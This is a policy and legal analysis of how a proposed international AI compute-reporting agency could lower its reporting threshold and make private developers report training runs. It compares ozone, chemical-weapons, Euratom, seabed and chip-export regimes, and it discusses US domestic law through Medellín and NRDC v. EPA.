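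In practice this takes about eight months. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the parties agreed on a set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most of them bound everyone from 5 August 1996. Under the same rule, State B would have to declare its company's run or leave the Agency. (Whether American courts would enforce such a decision is a question for the section on domestic law.)

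The voting rule originally gave large consumers more power, because the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. An amendment agreed in London in 1990, published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced the consumption requirement with the two separate majorities. The Agency's founders would face a similar choice. If they weighted votes by compute, one or two countries could probably block any change. If they required a majority among the members that host frontier developers and another among the rest, the hosts could block a change only by acting together. If six of the 60 members were hosts and everyone voted, the lower threshold would require 40 votes, including at least four from the hosts and 28 from the other members.

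The parties can tighten limits on listed chemicals by adjustment, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that states must ratify. They used both procedures at their September 1997 meeting. The adjustments took effect for all parties six months after the notice from the United Nations, while the amendment took effect in November 1999 and bound only the parties that had ratified it. The protocol also let parties opt out of a ban on importing certain products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from non-parties, by objecting to the list of products.

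A similar division would suit the Agency. Moving the threshold changes the extent of a duty members already have, much like tightening a limit on a listed chemical. Requiring members to report inference as well as training would create a new duty, which they should have to ratify.

### The chemical weapons annexes

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can block an ordinary amendment by voting against it. Article XV provides an easier procedure for administrative and technical changes to the annexes. The director-general has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the 41-member executive council must make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the council recommends the change and no member objects within a further 90 days, the change is approved. It binds all members 180 days after the director-general notifies them of the approval, so the procedure takes about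 a year.

A single objection sends the proposal to the next session of the conference of all members, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if members cannot reach consensus. State B could therefore delay the lower threshold but could not exempt itself after losing the vote.

The members used this procedure after the 2018 Novichok nerve agent poisonings in Salisbury, England. In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding chemicals of this type to the convention's most tightly controlled list. The conference agreed in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the proposal.

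State B might argue that a tenfold cut in the threshold is too important to count as technical. The Chemical Weapons Convention prevents that argument about its lists of chemicals by requiring every change to them to go through the easier procedure. It also excludes some subjects from that procedure, including the rules for challenge inspections, which one member can request at short notice when it suspects another. The Agency's treaty could likewise include the threshold in the procedure and exclude inspection rights.

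The table compares the five procedures, assuming that State B votes against the change or objects to it.

| Model | Approval needed | Time until it takes effect | Must State B declare the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment (Chicago Convention) | Two-thirds of the assembly, then ratification by at least two-thirds of members | No limit | Only if it ratifies |
| Aviation standard | Two-thirds of the council, unless most members disapprove | About three months after submission, or longer | No, if it notifies a difference |
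| Health regulations | Majority of the assembly | 12 months after notice | No, if it rejects within ten months |
| Ozone adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with a majority in both groups | Six months after notice | Yes |
| Chemical weapons annex | Council recommendation without objection, or two-thirds of the conference | 180 days after notice of approval | Yes |

### Separate agreements with each state

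The Agency could also set detailed duties in agreements with individual states, as the IAEA does in its safeguards agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but all three have agreements that give the IAEA access to particular sites. State C might similarly let the Agency inspect one data centre without becoming a member.

Separate agreements are hard to update. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that a standard protocol, which spared countries with very little nuclear material from most inspections, was too lenient. It revised the text, but each country with the old version had to agree to the new one, and some still had not done so nearly twenty years later. Lowering the compute threshold this way could take 60 negotiations, and State B could refuse to begin one. The agreements could instead refer to whatever threshold was in force in a common annex,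 but the founders would still need a procedure for changing the annex.

### What members may do about State C

State C has not joined the Agency, so none of the five procedures affects it. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that is not a party to it unless that state consents. State C would therefore have no obligations to the Agency even under the lower threshold, although the 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the firm ran there would be more than nine times the reporting limit.

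State C could accept a single duty without joining. Article 35 allows this if the members intend the treaty to extend that duty to outsiders and State C expressly accepts it in writing. Rights are easier to give, because Article 36 presumes that a state agrees unless it indicates otherwise. The members could offer State C access to the Agency's yearly totals on the condition that it files its own figures. State A could also require the firm to report what it ran abroad (the next section explains how treaty duties reach firms).

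If State C refused, members could restrict trade with it. The Montreal Protocol required its parties to ban imports of the first group of listed chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Parties also had to discourage exports of the technology for making and using the chemicals, and to stop new subsidies, credits and insurance for exports that would help non-parties produce them. Parties could still trade in the chemicals with a non-party if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the controls and had submitted data to prove it.

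The protocol also treats a party as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. The Agency could do something similar to discourage opt-outs. If State B rejected the lower threshold, members might restrict its purchases of AI chips until it began declaring the smaller runs.

Such measures would have to be lawful in themselves. A state may sometimes break an obligation in response to another state's wrongdoing, but State C does no wrong by staying out. No general rule of international law obliges countries to sell one another chips, but most countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules forbid most export bans between members. The rules allow exceptions for measures that protect human health and for some security measures. No government has brought a WTO case against the ozone bans, so their legality remains untested.

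Chip bans would probably be harder to defend than the ozone parties' trade bans, because the danger from an undeclared training run is more speculative than the well-understood threat to health from ozone loss. The security exception covers goods that supply armed forces and measures taken in war or another "emergency in international relations", so it fits a ban aimed at a military rival better than one that also covers friendly non-members. In 2019, a WTO panel in a transit dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether such an emergency existed. Exempting non-members that declared their runs and let the Agency verify them would make a ban easier to defend, because it would then apply to states for withholding information and not for refusing to join.

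A ban also works only if members control the supply. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least eleven ratifying parties accounted for two-thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption, so non-parties risked losing access to much of the market. The narrow chip supply chain that Belfield describes could give the Agency's members similar influence. But Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so the treaty would need a special provision for it to take part.

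### Speed against fresh consent

Supporters of fast rule-making argue that a fixed compute threshold soon stops doing its job. At the yearly halving imagined in the first section, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ within three years to cover the same models. Three years is not a long time for a treaty amendment. An Agency that relied on ratification would probably spend much of its life collecting reports under a threshold that its own experts thought was wrong. (Some draft AI treaties would allow emergency changes within days or weeks, which the later section on the proposals compares.)

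Opponents reply that a parliament that approves reporting above 10²⁶ FLOP has not approved it above 10²⁵. The lower threshold could require new domestic laws, expose more companies' plans to foreign officials and give inspectors reasons to visit more sites. The government that agreed to the procedure may have left office long before the vote. The rejections of the health amendments show that states care about consenting to changes even when they may opt out.

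The Montreal Protocol suggests that binding majority decisions can be reconciled with state consent. Every UN member has joined it, although it allows a majority to tighten limits on listed chemicals against a party's will. The United States Senate approved it in 1988 by 83 votes to none. Parties knew in advance which chemicals an adjustment could affect, they have made adjustments by consensus, and staying out would have restricted their trade. A state that accepts such a clause consents in advance only to limited changes, which is easier to defend than consent to whatever the organisation may decide.

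An adjustment procedure modelled on the Montreal Protocol is therefore the best choice for the threshold, with two additions. The treaty should fix a range, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so that parliaments know the lowest threshold they could face. It should also give states time to legislate. The health regulations allow a state that cannot change its laws in time to declare this and take up to 12 more months. With the same allowance, the lower threshold would bind all members after six months, and the slowest would have to comply within 18. The model clause in the section on powers gave this decision to the Agency's board, but a meeting of all members would be better because every state bound by the new threshold would have a vote.

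The Agency would have fewer members if they could not opt out of changes to its rules. The United States accepted binding changes when it ratified the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its rejection of the health amendments suggests that it would be reluctant now. China might also refuse to let other countries decide what its developers must disclose. If either country would join only with an opt-out, the founders should probably agree to one. If a member kept a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP when the Agency lowered it to 10²⁵, the Agency would not receive reports on that member's runs between the two thresholds. The member would still have to declare its largest runs and admit inspectors, which it would not have to do if it stayed out of the Agency altogether.

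## How treaty duties reach private developers

A state can accept all of the Agency's rules without binding any company. In a 1928 advisory opinion about railway workers in Danzig, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a treaty cannot by itself give private persons rights or duties, unless its parties intend to set rules for individuals that national courts will enforce. Most treaties don't do this, and under an ordinary one the firm in the running example would have no duty to the Agency. State A would have to declare the 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and would need some way to make the firm supply that number.

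In other fields, governments have applied treaty duties to firms in four ways: passing national laws, giving an international body direct authority over companies, having companies sign contracts, and making market access depend on compliance. The first three could probably produce a figure for the 70% of the run in State B, but it is harder to get one for the 30% in State C, which never joined.

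### National laws: the chemical industry

Thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint ink and can be converted into mustard gas in one short chemical step. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires its members to declare any plant that produces, processes or consumes more than a tonne of it in a year.

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to submit certain chemical plants to international verification and file declarations about them. Article VII requires each member to pass the necessary laws and name a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under those laws, companies report their plants' tonnage to their own government. The government then sends the OPCW each plant's name, owner, location and output, along with national totals, within 90 days after the year ends. At least 60 days before each year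 begins, it also declares what the plants expect to make. American companies file with the Commerce Department by the end of February, which leaves their government about a month to check and forward the figures.

If a company lies about its tonnage, it answers to its own government under national law. The OPCW can raise the matter only with the state. It is less clear whether the state has broken the convention. International law doesn't normally treat a private company's lie as an act of the state, but the declaration is the state's own document, and the convention doesn't specify what follows when a government passes on a false number in good faith. The Agency's treaty should settle this, perhaps by giving the government a fixed time to investigate and correct the figure, and treating failure to do so as a breach.

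Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, points out that the OPCW has 193 members but cannot make a private company in San Francisco submit its model evaluations for review. AI models are outside the OPCW's mandate, but a wider mandate alone would not give it this power, because even chemical companies report under national law, which the OPCW depends on parliaments to pass. In the early 2020s, about 25 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, only about 120 members had laws covering all the basic measures. Similar gaps in national law would matter less for frontier developers, which are based in very few countries, than for data centres, which a firm could build in almost any country with enough electricity.

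An exact copy of the chemical system would not cover the work in State C, because members declare only plants under their own jurisdiction or control. Article VII requires members to extend their criminal law to nationals abroad, but only to individuals and only for activities that the convention prohibits. It would not apply to a company abroad that fails to file a report, because a company is not an individual and failing to report is not a prohibited activity.

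The model mandate clause in the section on powers avoids this gap because its reporting duty depends on where the firm has its seat. International law generally lets a state regulate its own companies' conduct abroad. State A could demand the training records at the firm's headquarters and punish the firm for withholding them, though it couldn't send officials into the data centre. State C could make this harder with a blocking law, which forbids companies to hand certain information to foreign authorities. The firm would then have to break one country's law or the other's. France has had a blocking law since 1968.

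If the firm moved its next run to another member state, that state would declare the site. If it moved its seat to State C, State A would lose jurisdiction over the firm's work abroad. The chemical convention discourages this kind of move by barring members from trading thiodiglycol and similar chemicals with non-members, a ban in force since 2000.

### Direct duties: Euratom

Nuclear operators in the European Union report to an international body, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), without going through their governments. Six states founded Euratom by treaty in 1957. It now has the same members as the EU, and the European Commission runs its safeguards. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) describes this supervision as an exclusive competence of the Community, meaning that member states have handed it over. The current rules took effect on 6 July 2025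 and replaced a 2005 regulation (European Commission, 2025).

*Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) applies to "any person or undertaking" that sets up or operates a nuclear installation. An operator must send the European Commission a full technical description at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. Within 15 days of the end of each month, it must then report what material came in and what went out. Each calendar year it measures all nuclear material on site and reports the difference between that inventory and its books, which the regulation calls "material unaccounted for". If the Commission asks for an explanation of a report, the operator normally has three weeks to reply.

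The regulation also specifies who is responsible for mistakes. A representative chosen by the member state must collect the information for a nuclear site's yearly description and file it on time. The operators are responsible for its accuracy and completeness, except for buildings that involve no nuclear material, which are the member state's responsibility. A frontier developer's data centre could have a similar arrangement, with the landlord responsible for information about the building and its power supply, and the developer for information about the chips and what they computed.

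The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives the Commission's inspectors access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. The Commission must consult a state before an inspector's first assignment there, but not before that inspector's later assignments. It may also sanction companies directly, and the mildest sanction is a warning. In 1990 it sanctioned ANF Lingen, a German fuel manufacturer, by putting it under outside administration for four months over an unreported shipment of enriched uranium to the United States.

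If these rules applied to compute, the operator in State B would have to tell the Agency about its data centre more than six months before the first chips arrived, and report every month how many chips it had. No ministry could delay or edit the figures. The system would work better for chips than for FLOP, because an inspector can still count chips a year later, while a finished training run leaves only records.

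Euratom's rules apply to installations inside the Community, so they would not cover the work in State C, but they do cover exports. Operators must notify the Commission at least eight working days before packing nuclear material for export if the shipment exceeds a set quantity. Smaller shipments to the same country are added together over twelve months, so an exporter can't avoid the duty by splitting up a large one. Under a similar rule, the Agency would learn if the firm moved 30,000 chips from State B to State C, but not how they were used there. It would not learn about chips the firm bought elsewhere for State C.

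A company gains little by moving within the Community because it still reports to the same Commission under the same rules. If someone outside the Community controls an installation, its local management must meet the obligations. Brokers who arrange sales of nuclear material must keep records for five years after a contract ends, and the Agency's founders might want a similar duty for companies that resell computing time. If a country leaves the Community, however, its operators no longer have a direct duty under the treaty. British operators have reported to a national regulator since the United Kingdom's departure from Euratom took full effect at the start of 2021.

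Direct authority is probably the most reliable of the four methods, and the least likely to attract the United States or China. Euratom's members share a court that can rule against a company or a government, and their national courts apply Community rules as law, but a worldwide Agency would start with neither of these advantages. Even within Euratom, the regulation excludes French installations and materials assigned to defence, and a government that hosts frontier developers would surely ask for an exemption at least as broad.

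### Contract and sponsorship: the deep seabed

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to explore for metals on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a member state to sponsor it. The company sends the Authority a report every year and agrees in the contract to admit inspectors. Disputes about the contract can go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, one of the few international courts in which a company can be a party.

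Nauru, a Pacific island state with about ten thousand people, sponsored one such company and began to worry that an accident at sea could cost more than the country could pay. The Authority's council asked the chamber what a sponsoring state is legally responsible for, and the judges answered unanimously in February 2011.

They held that a sponsoring state's main duty is due diligence, which means doing its utmost to make its contractor comply, but the state doesn't guarantee that the contractor will. It must adopt and enforce laws and administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for this. A private agreement between the state and the contractor is not enough, partly because outsiders can't see it. The standard of diligence rises with the risk of the activity and can change as knowledge improves. Sponsors also have some duties of their own, such as assisting the Authority and taking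 a precautionary approach to environmental harm.

Suppose State A sponsored the firm in the example, and the firm declared the run at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of only about 12%. State A would have a hard time proving due diligence if it forwarded the number without asking why it was so low. It would probably have met its duty if it had a reporting law and compared the figure with electricity records, even if the firm still deceived it. The firm would have breached its contract with the Agency in both cases.

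The Agency's treaty should make one change to the rule in the 2011 opinion and treat a sponsor's lack of diligence as a breach in itself. The judges held that a sponsor is liable only if it failed in its own duties and the failure caused damage. Pollution causes measurable damage, but a false FLOP figure may cause none for years, or ever, so State A would face little risk of liability.

The judges also held that rich and poor sponsoring states generally have the same duties, because otherwise companies would register in countries with weak rules. If a sponsor withdraws, the contractor must find another, normally within six months, or lose its contract. The risk of losing the contract deters a company only while it has no other way to get what it wants. In April 2025 The Metals Company, the Canadian parent of Nauru's contractor, applied through an American subsidiary for a mining permit from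 the United States, which has never joined the convention.

The Agency would have even less to offer than the Seabed Authority, because it would own neither chips nor land. Its members would have to give developers a reason to sign, for example by refusing permits for large data centres to any developer without a contract. The contract could cover all of a firm's runs, wherever they took place, so the firm would have to declare the 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in State C. This is a great advantage over a duty tied to territory. Inspectors would still need State C's permission to enter, and the contract would not bind a separate company that ran the data centre there.

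### Voluntary agreements with developers

A developer could also sign an agreement directly with the Agency, without any state taking part. This agreement would not be a treaty, however formally it was signed. In 1952 the International Court of Justice held that an oil concession between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was only a contract, although the British and Iranian governments had negotiated over it at the League of Nations. The Agency's agreement would bind the developer only if some system of contract law made it binding, usually the national law that the parties chose.

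The World Health Organization has contracts of this kind with vaccine makers. Since 2011, companies that receive samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses through its laboratory network have had to promise something in return, such as a share of the vaccine they produce in a pandemic. These promises are specific enough for an arbitrator to enforce.

Most promises by AI developers are not enforceable contracts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but the commitments were voluntary and no one could enforce them. According to Sofi, the AI developer Anthropic removed a commitment from its safety policy in February 2026. The commitment had been to pause development if it couldn't show adequate safeguards before its models crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic was able to change the policy because it had written the policy itself. It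 argued that such commitments don't work when competitors make none.

Even a proper contract would give the Agency modest remedies. Courts usually award compensation for loss, and the Agency would struggle to show what loss an incorrect figure had caused. The contract could set a fixed sum for each false declaration, let auditors see the firm's records and send disputes to arbitration. The developer would want the arbitration clause too, since international organisations are generally immune from suit in national courts. Other states would have rights only if the contract granted them. A voluntary contract could cover the work in State C as fully as a sponsored one, but the firm could refuse to renew it, and State A would have no duty to object.

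### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose that the international body should leave firms entirely to national regulators. Their International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions by checking whether a country's rules and regulators met agreed minimum standards, somewhat as the Financial Action Task Force assesses countries' controls on money laundering.

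Participating states would apply pressure through trade, by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so that each country would have enforcement written into its own law. Governments that wanted to treat an offender leniently would then have to organise a joint exception, whereas under most treaties it is the governments that want enforcement that must organise.

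The proposal relies on national regulators partly because a state with frontier developers may fear that foreign inspectors will learn its companies' methods and pass them on. A domestic regulator reduces that risk. Countries without the staff to monitor firms could ask the organisation to do it. The proposal covers only civilian AI and addresses safety standards in general, which might include compute reporting.

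Under this system, the firm would report the run to State A's regulator, and the organisation might never see the figure. The firm would answer to the regulator for a false figure, and State A would risk its certificate only if its supervision fell below the standard. Removing the certificate would punish every AI company in the country for one firm's lie, so the organisation would probably hesitate to remove it, especially from a large economy.

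If the firm moved to an uncertified country, it would lose its customers in certified ones. It would also lose them by doing part of the run in State C, if the rules treated a model as foreign when only 30% of its training took place there. The firm could move that work elsewhere, or State C could seek certification and start supervising its data centres. Otherwise, the 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would stay unreported. The ban would also be hard to apply, because a trained model is a file of numbers and customs officers can't tell from it where the training took place. Importers would need a reliable declaration of origin, which would require somebody to report the compute.

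### Conditions on chips

Chips are easier to control than finished models because few companies make the advanced ones. The United States has used this advantage to regulate data centres abroad. American export rules already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop this (BIS 2026). It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

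A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give certain foreign companies access to a large amount of computing power. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the chips in the running example work with 16-bit numbers, each counts for 16,000 units, and the 30,000 in State C total 40 times the limit. The American threshold is far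 stricter than the Agency's, since 750 such chips at 40% utilisation would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

Two parts of the rule would be useful in a reporting treaty. It adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share workloads, so a firm can't avoid the rule by splitting a run among several sites. It also applies after the chips are delivered. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that later starts providing the restricted access needs permission, even if its chips are already in place. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and a refusal to provide enough information is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping.

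The rule also creates a limited reporting system. Exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally require a licence, with an exception for recipients that have American headquarters or an American ultimate parent. To use the exception, the supplier must report each month's transactions to BIS by the first business day of the next month. According to National Law Review, the reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its processing performance and the quantity. BIS will therefore know where many of these chips went, but the reports don't include what anyone trained on them.

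Agency members that export chips could use the same technique, with a disclosure test in place of the nationality test. They would license chips for State C only if the operator there agreed to declare large training runs, and the condition would carry over to any resale. The operator would then have to report the 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, if the duty covered each site's share of a large run. The report would go to the exporting government, so the treaty would have to require that government to pass the figure on to the Agency. An operator that reported falsely would risk penalties under the exporter's law and the loss of future supplies. It could avoid these obligations only by getting good enough chips from a country outside the system.

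State C would have reason to resent these conditions, since they would in effect apply a treaty it never joined. The exporting country may also lack the power under its own law to impose them. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed legislation to do so. The next section covers the limits of American law.

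Host countries may also start to collect some of this information themselves. Shortly before the American rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If State C did the same for its own reasons, it might share the figures without joining the Agency.

### Who should have to report

For the run in the example, the four methods lead to these results.

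| Method | Who reports to whom | Who answers for a false figure | Does anyone report State C's 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | Firm to its government, which reports to the Agency | Firm to its government; government to the Agency, as the treaty provides | Yes, if the duty follows the firm's seat; no, if it follows the site |
| Direct duty, as in Euratom | Operator to the Agency | Operator | No |
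| Contract with sponsorship | Firm to the Agency | Firm; State A if it lacked due diligence | Yes, if the contract covers all runs |
| Market access | Firm to its regulator, or operator to the chip exporter's government | Firm or operator; a badly supervised country may lose its certificate | Only if State C is certified or its operator accepts a chip condition |

The developer is the obvious candidate for the reporting duty, because only it knows the total compute for a run spread over several countries, but it also has the strongest motive to understate that total. Basing the duty on incorporation adds another problem, because a company can change its place of registration with some paperwork. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice treated a company as belonging to the state where it was incorporated and had its registered office, even though most of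 its shareholders were apparently from elsewhere. If a firm in State A put its foreign work into a subsidiary registered in State C, that subsidiary would be a foreign company. State A should therefore require the parent to report every run that it or its subsidiaries control. The American chip rule is based on the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters for a similar reason.

A data centre is hard to move, and the host state can send police to it. Its operator knows how many chips are on site and how much power they draw. But when a training run is split between states, an operator in one state sees only that state's part. An operator that only rents out the building may not know what its tenant is doing there.

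Cloud providers are a better source of information when the developer rents its chips. They have to know who is paying, for how many chips and for how long. They may not know who ultimately benefits, since a customer can train a model for someone else. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the American rule is meant to cover such arrangements by considering the company behind the direct customer. A provider also can't always tell training from inference without examining its customer's work, which most customers would refuse to allow.

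The legal owner of the chips is the weakest choice for reporting training runs, because it may be a bank or leasing company that has never seen the chips. Owners could still supply a register of chip locations. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register in which each piece of specialised hardware has a unique number.

Two parties should probably report the same run independently. The developer would declare the total to the state where its ultimate parent has its seat. Whoever operates the chips, whether a data centre company, a cloud provider or the developer, would declare capacity and large customers to the host state. Both states would send the figures to the Agency. In the example, State A would report 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and State B 2.2 × 10²⁶, and the Agency could tell from the difference how much of the run took place outside its members' territory.

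The firm could defeat this comparison by declaring only 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because the two reports would then agree. The Agency could also check export records. If they showed 30,000 chips going to State C for the firm's use, the Agency could calculate that those chips would do 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, and ask State A what the firm had used them for.

Double reporting costs more, and companies will complain that they are giving the same secrets to two governments. But there are few frontier developers, and the operators' reports could leave out everything about the model. The second report would also keep the Agency partly informed if the firm moved its seat to State C. The Agency would no longer receive a total for the run, but State B would still have to report the 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP performed on its territory.

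## What domestic law allows in the United States, the European Union and China

Developers and data centre operators file their declarations with a government, and the Agency receives only what that government's law lets it collect and pass on. Gaps in the law would do little harm in most countries, because nobody trains frontier models there. They matter in the United States and China, which are home to most frontier developers, and in the European Union, where most of those developers want to sell. If State A in the running example is the United States and no American statute requires the firm to report, the other members could still not learn that the run used 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, however good their own laws were.

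### How the United States could join

American lawyers use the word "treaty" more narrowly than international lawyers do. Mulligan (2018), in *International Law and Agreements*, reserves it for an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate approves and the President then ratifies. Any other binding agreement is an executive agreement. The encyclopedia entry *Executive Agreements* distinguishes those that carry out an existing treaty, those that Congress approves (congressional-executive agreements), and those that rest on the President's own constitutional powers (sole executive agreements).

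A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention got 74 in 1997, and the nuclear test-ban treaty got 48 in 1999. The Senate may also attach conditions, which the President must accept in order to ratify the treaty, as Mulligan notes. A ban on reservations would not prevent this. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, yet the Senate attached 28 conditions, including one that kept chemical samples from leaving the country for analysis.

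A congressional-executive agreement needs only simple majorities in both houses, though Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate. The United States joined the International Labour Organization this way in 1934 and the World Health Organization in 1948. *Laws as Treaties?* describes the prevailing view as being that this route can always replace a treaty, and objects that, on this logic, President Wilson could have taken the country into the League of Nations by statute. Courts have not settled the point, and in 2001 a federal appeals court declined to decide whether the North American Free Trade Agreement should have been a treaty. Compute reporting is a fairly safe subject for this route because reporting rules regulate business, which Congress already has the power to do. Congress would also have to pass a statute to bind the firms, so one act could approve membership and impose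 the reporting duties.

A President acting alone could promise much less. Federal employees who reveal a company's secrets commit a crime unless the disclosure is "authorized by law", and in 1979 the Supreme Court held that this authority must come from Congress. A sole executive agreement would therefore probably not let officials pass a firm's figures to the Agency, and the next President could abandon it. A non-binding arrangement would be weaker still, and Congress would now learn of it. Since a 2022 amendment, the State Department has had to send Congress the texts of certain non-binding instruments every month, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

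### Medellín and the limits of a treaty promise

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is the leading case on treaty duties that Congress has not written into law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to consular help, and that it owed them a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. José Medellín, one of the 51, was on death row in Texas for murder. He asked for his review, but the Texas courts refused.

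In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Texas by six votes to three. A treaty is domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if the treaty itself conveys an intention to be "self-executing" and the United States ratifies it on that basis. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the judgments of the International Court of Justice, which the majority read as a promise of future action by the political branches. No one had identified a country whose courts treated such judgments as binding. The President could not make the judgment binding on his own, because only Congress can turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law. Texas executed Medellín that August, although the United States still owed him a review of his conviction and sentence under international law.

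The Agency's treaty would almost certainly not be self-executing, since its main duties would be for members to file declarations and pass laws. If its tribunal ordered the United States to admit inspectors, the order would bind the country but not the manager of the data centre. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* (2014) points out that the majority accepted that Congress could give an international body's rulings domestic effect. Congress can also take that effect away. A later statute overrides a treaty in American courts but leaves the country in breach of it internationally, according to the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law*.

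### Methyl bromide and later decisions

*Medellín* concerned a court judgment. The closest American precedent on rules that treaty members make after ratification is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

Methyl bromide is a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted its limits so that developed countries had to stop producing and consuming the chemical by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties agreed on. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for critical uses in 2005. Of this, 7,659 tons could be new production and consumption, and the other 1,283 had to come from existing stocks. They also said governments should take account of available stocks, and an earlier decision permitted new production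 only where stocks fell short.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tons. According to the record, the national stockpile appeared to be at least as large as the year's allowance, but the EPA did not reduce new production and also let non-critical users draw on the stockpile. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. It argued that decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties were binding on the EPA because the Clean Air Act allowed exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol".

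All three judges disagreed. The D.C. Circuit held that the decisions were side agreements made after ratification, not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act, and could not be enforced in federal court. The protocol contained no conditions for critical uses, so the decisions filled a gap in its text rather than interpreting it. The exemption clause was an "agreement to agree", which courts usually don't enforce even in a private contract. The other parties had also not used the protocol's non-compliance procedure against the United States, which suggested that they saw the decisions as political commitments. The court compared the decisions to a hypothetical agreement under a fuel-saving treaty with France and Germany. If the three governments later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, the court reasoned, nobody would think American law had changed.

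The judges also had constitutional doubts about treating the decisions as law. That would mean Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the President's signature and the Senate's approval. They avoided ruling on this by treating the decisions as political. Judge Edwards, who wrote separately, stressed that the holding was "precise and limited".

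Cotter (2008) argues that the holding itself violates the separation of powers. The argument has some merit, because Congress had told the EPA to stay consistent with the protocol, and after the ruling nobody could enforce much of that instruction in court. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also questions whether such decisions are only political commitments. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the point.

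### An American threshold that can move

A definition in the Clean Air Act matters more for the Agency than the holding does. Congress defined the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties", so the statute covers adjusted limits, but the definition does not mention decisions. Both sides in the case agreed that the 2004 decisions were not adjustments, and the judges did not have to decide whether Congress may adopt future adjustments in advance. Their doubts would apply to adjustments too, since the Senate doesn't vote on those either.

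If the Agency lowered its threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP but Congress had written 10²⁶ into the statute, US law would not require a developer to report a planned run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The United States would be in breach once the Agency's change took effect. Congress could avoid this by adopting whatever threshold the Agency sets, as it did with the ozone adjustments, but a developer would then have a serious constitutional argument against the statute.

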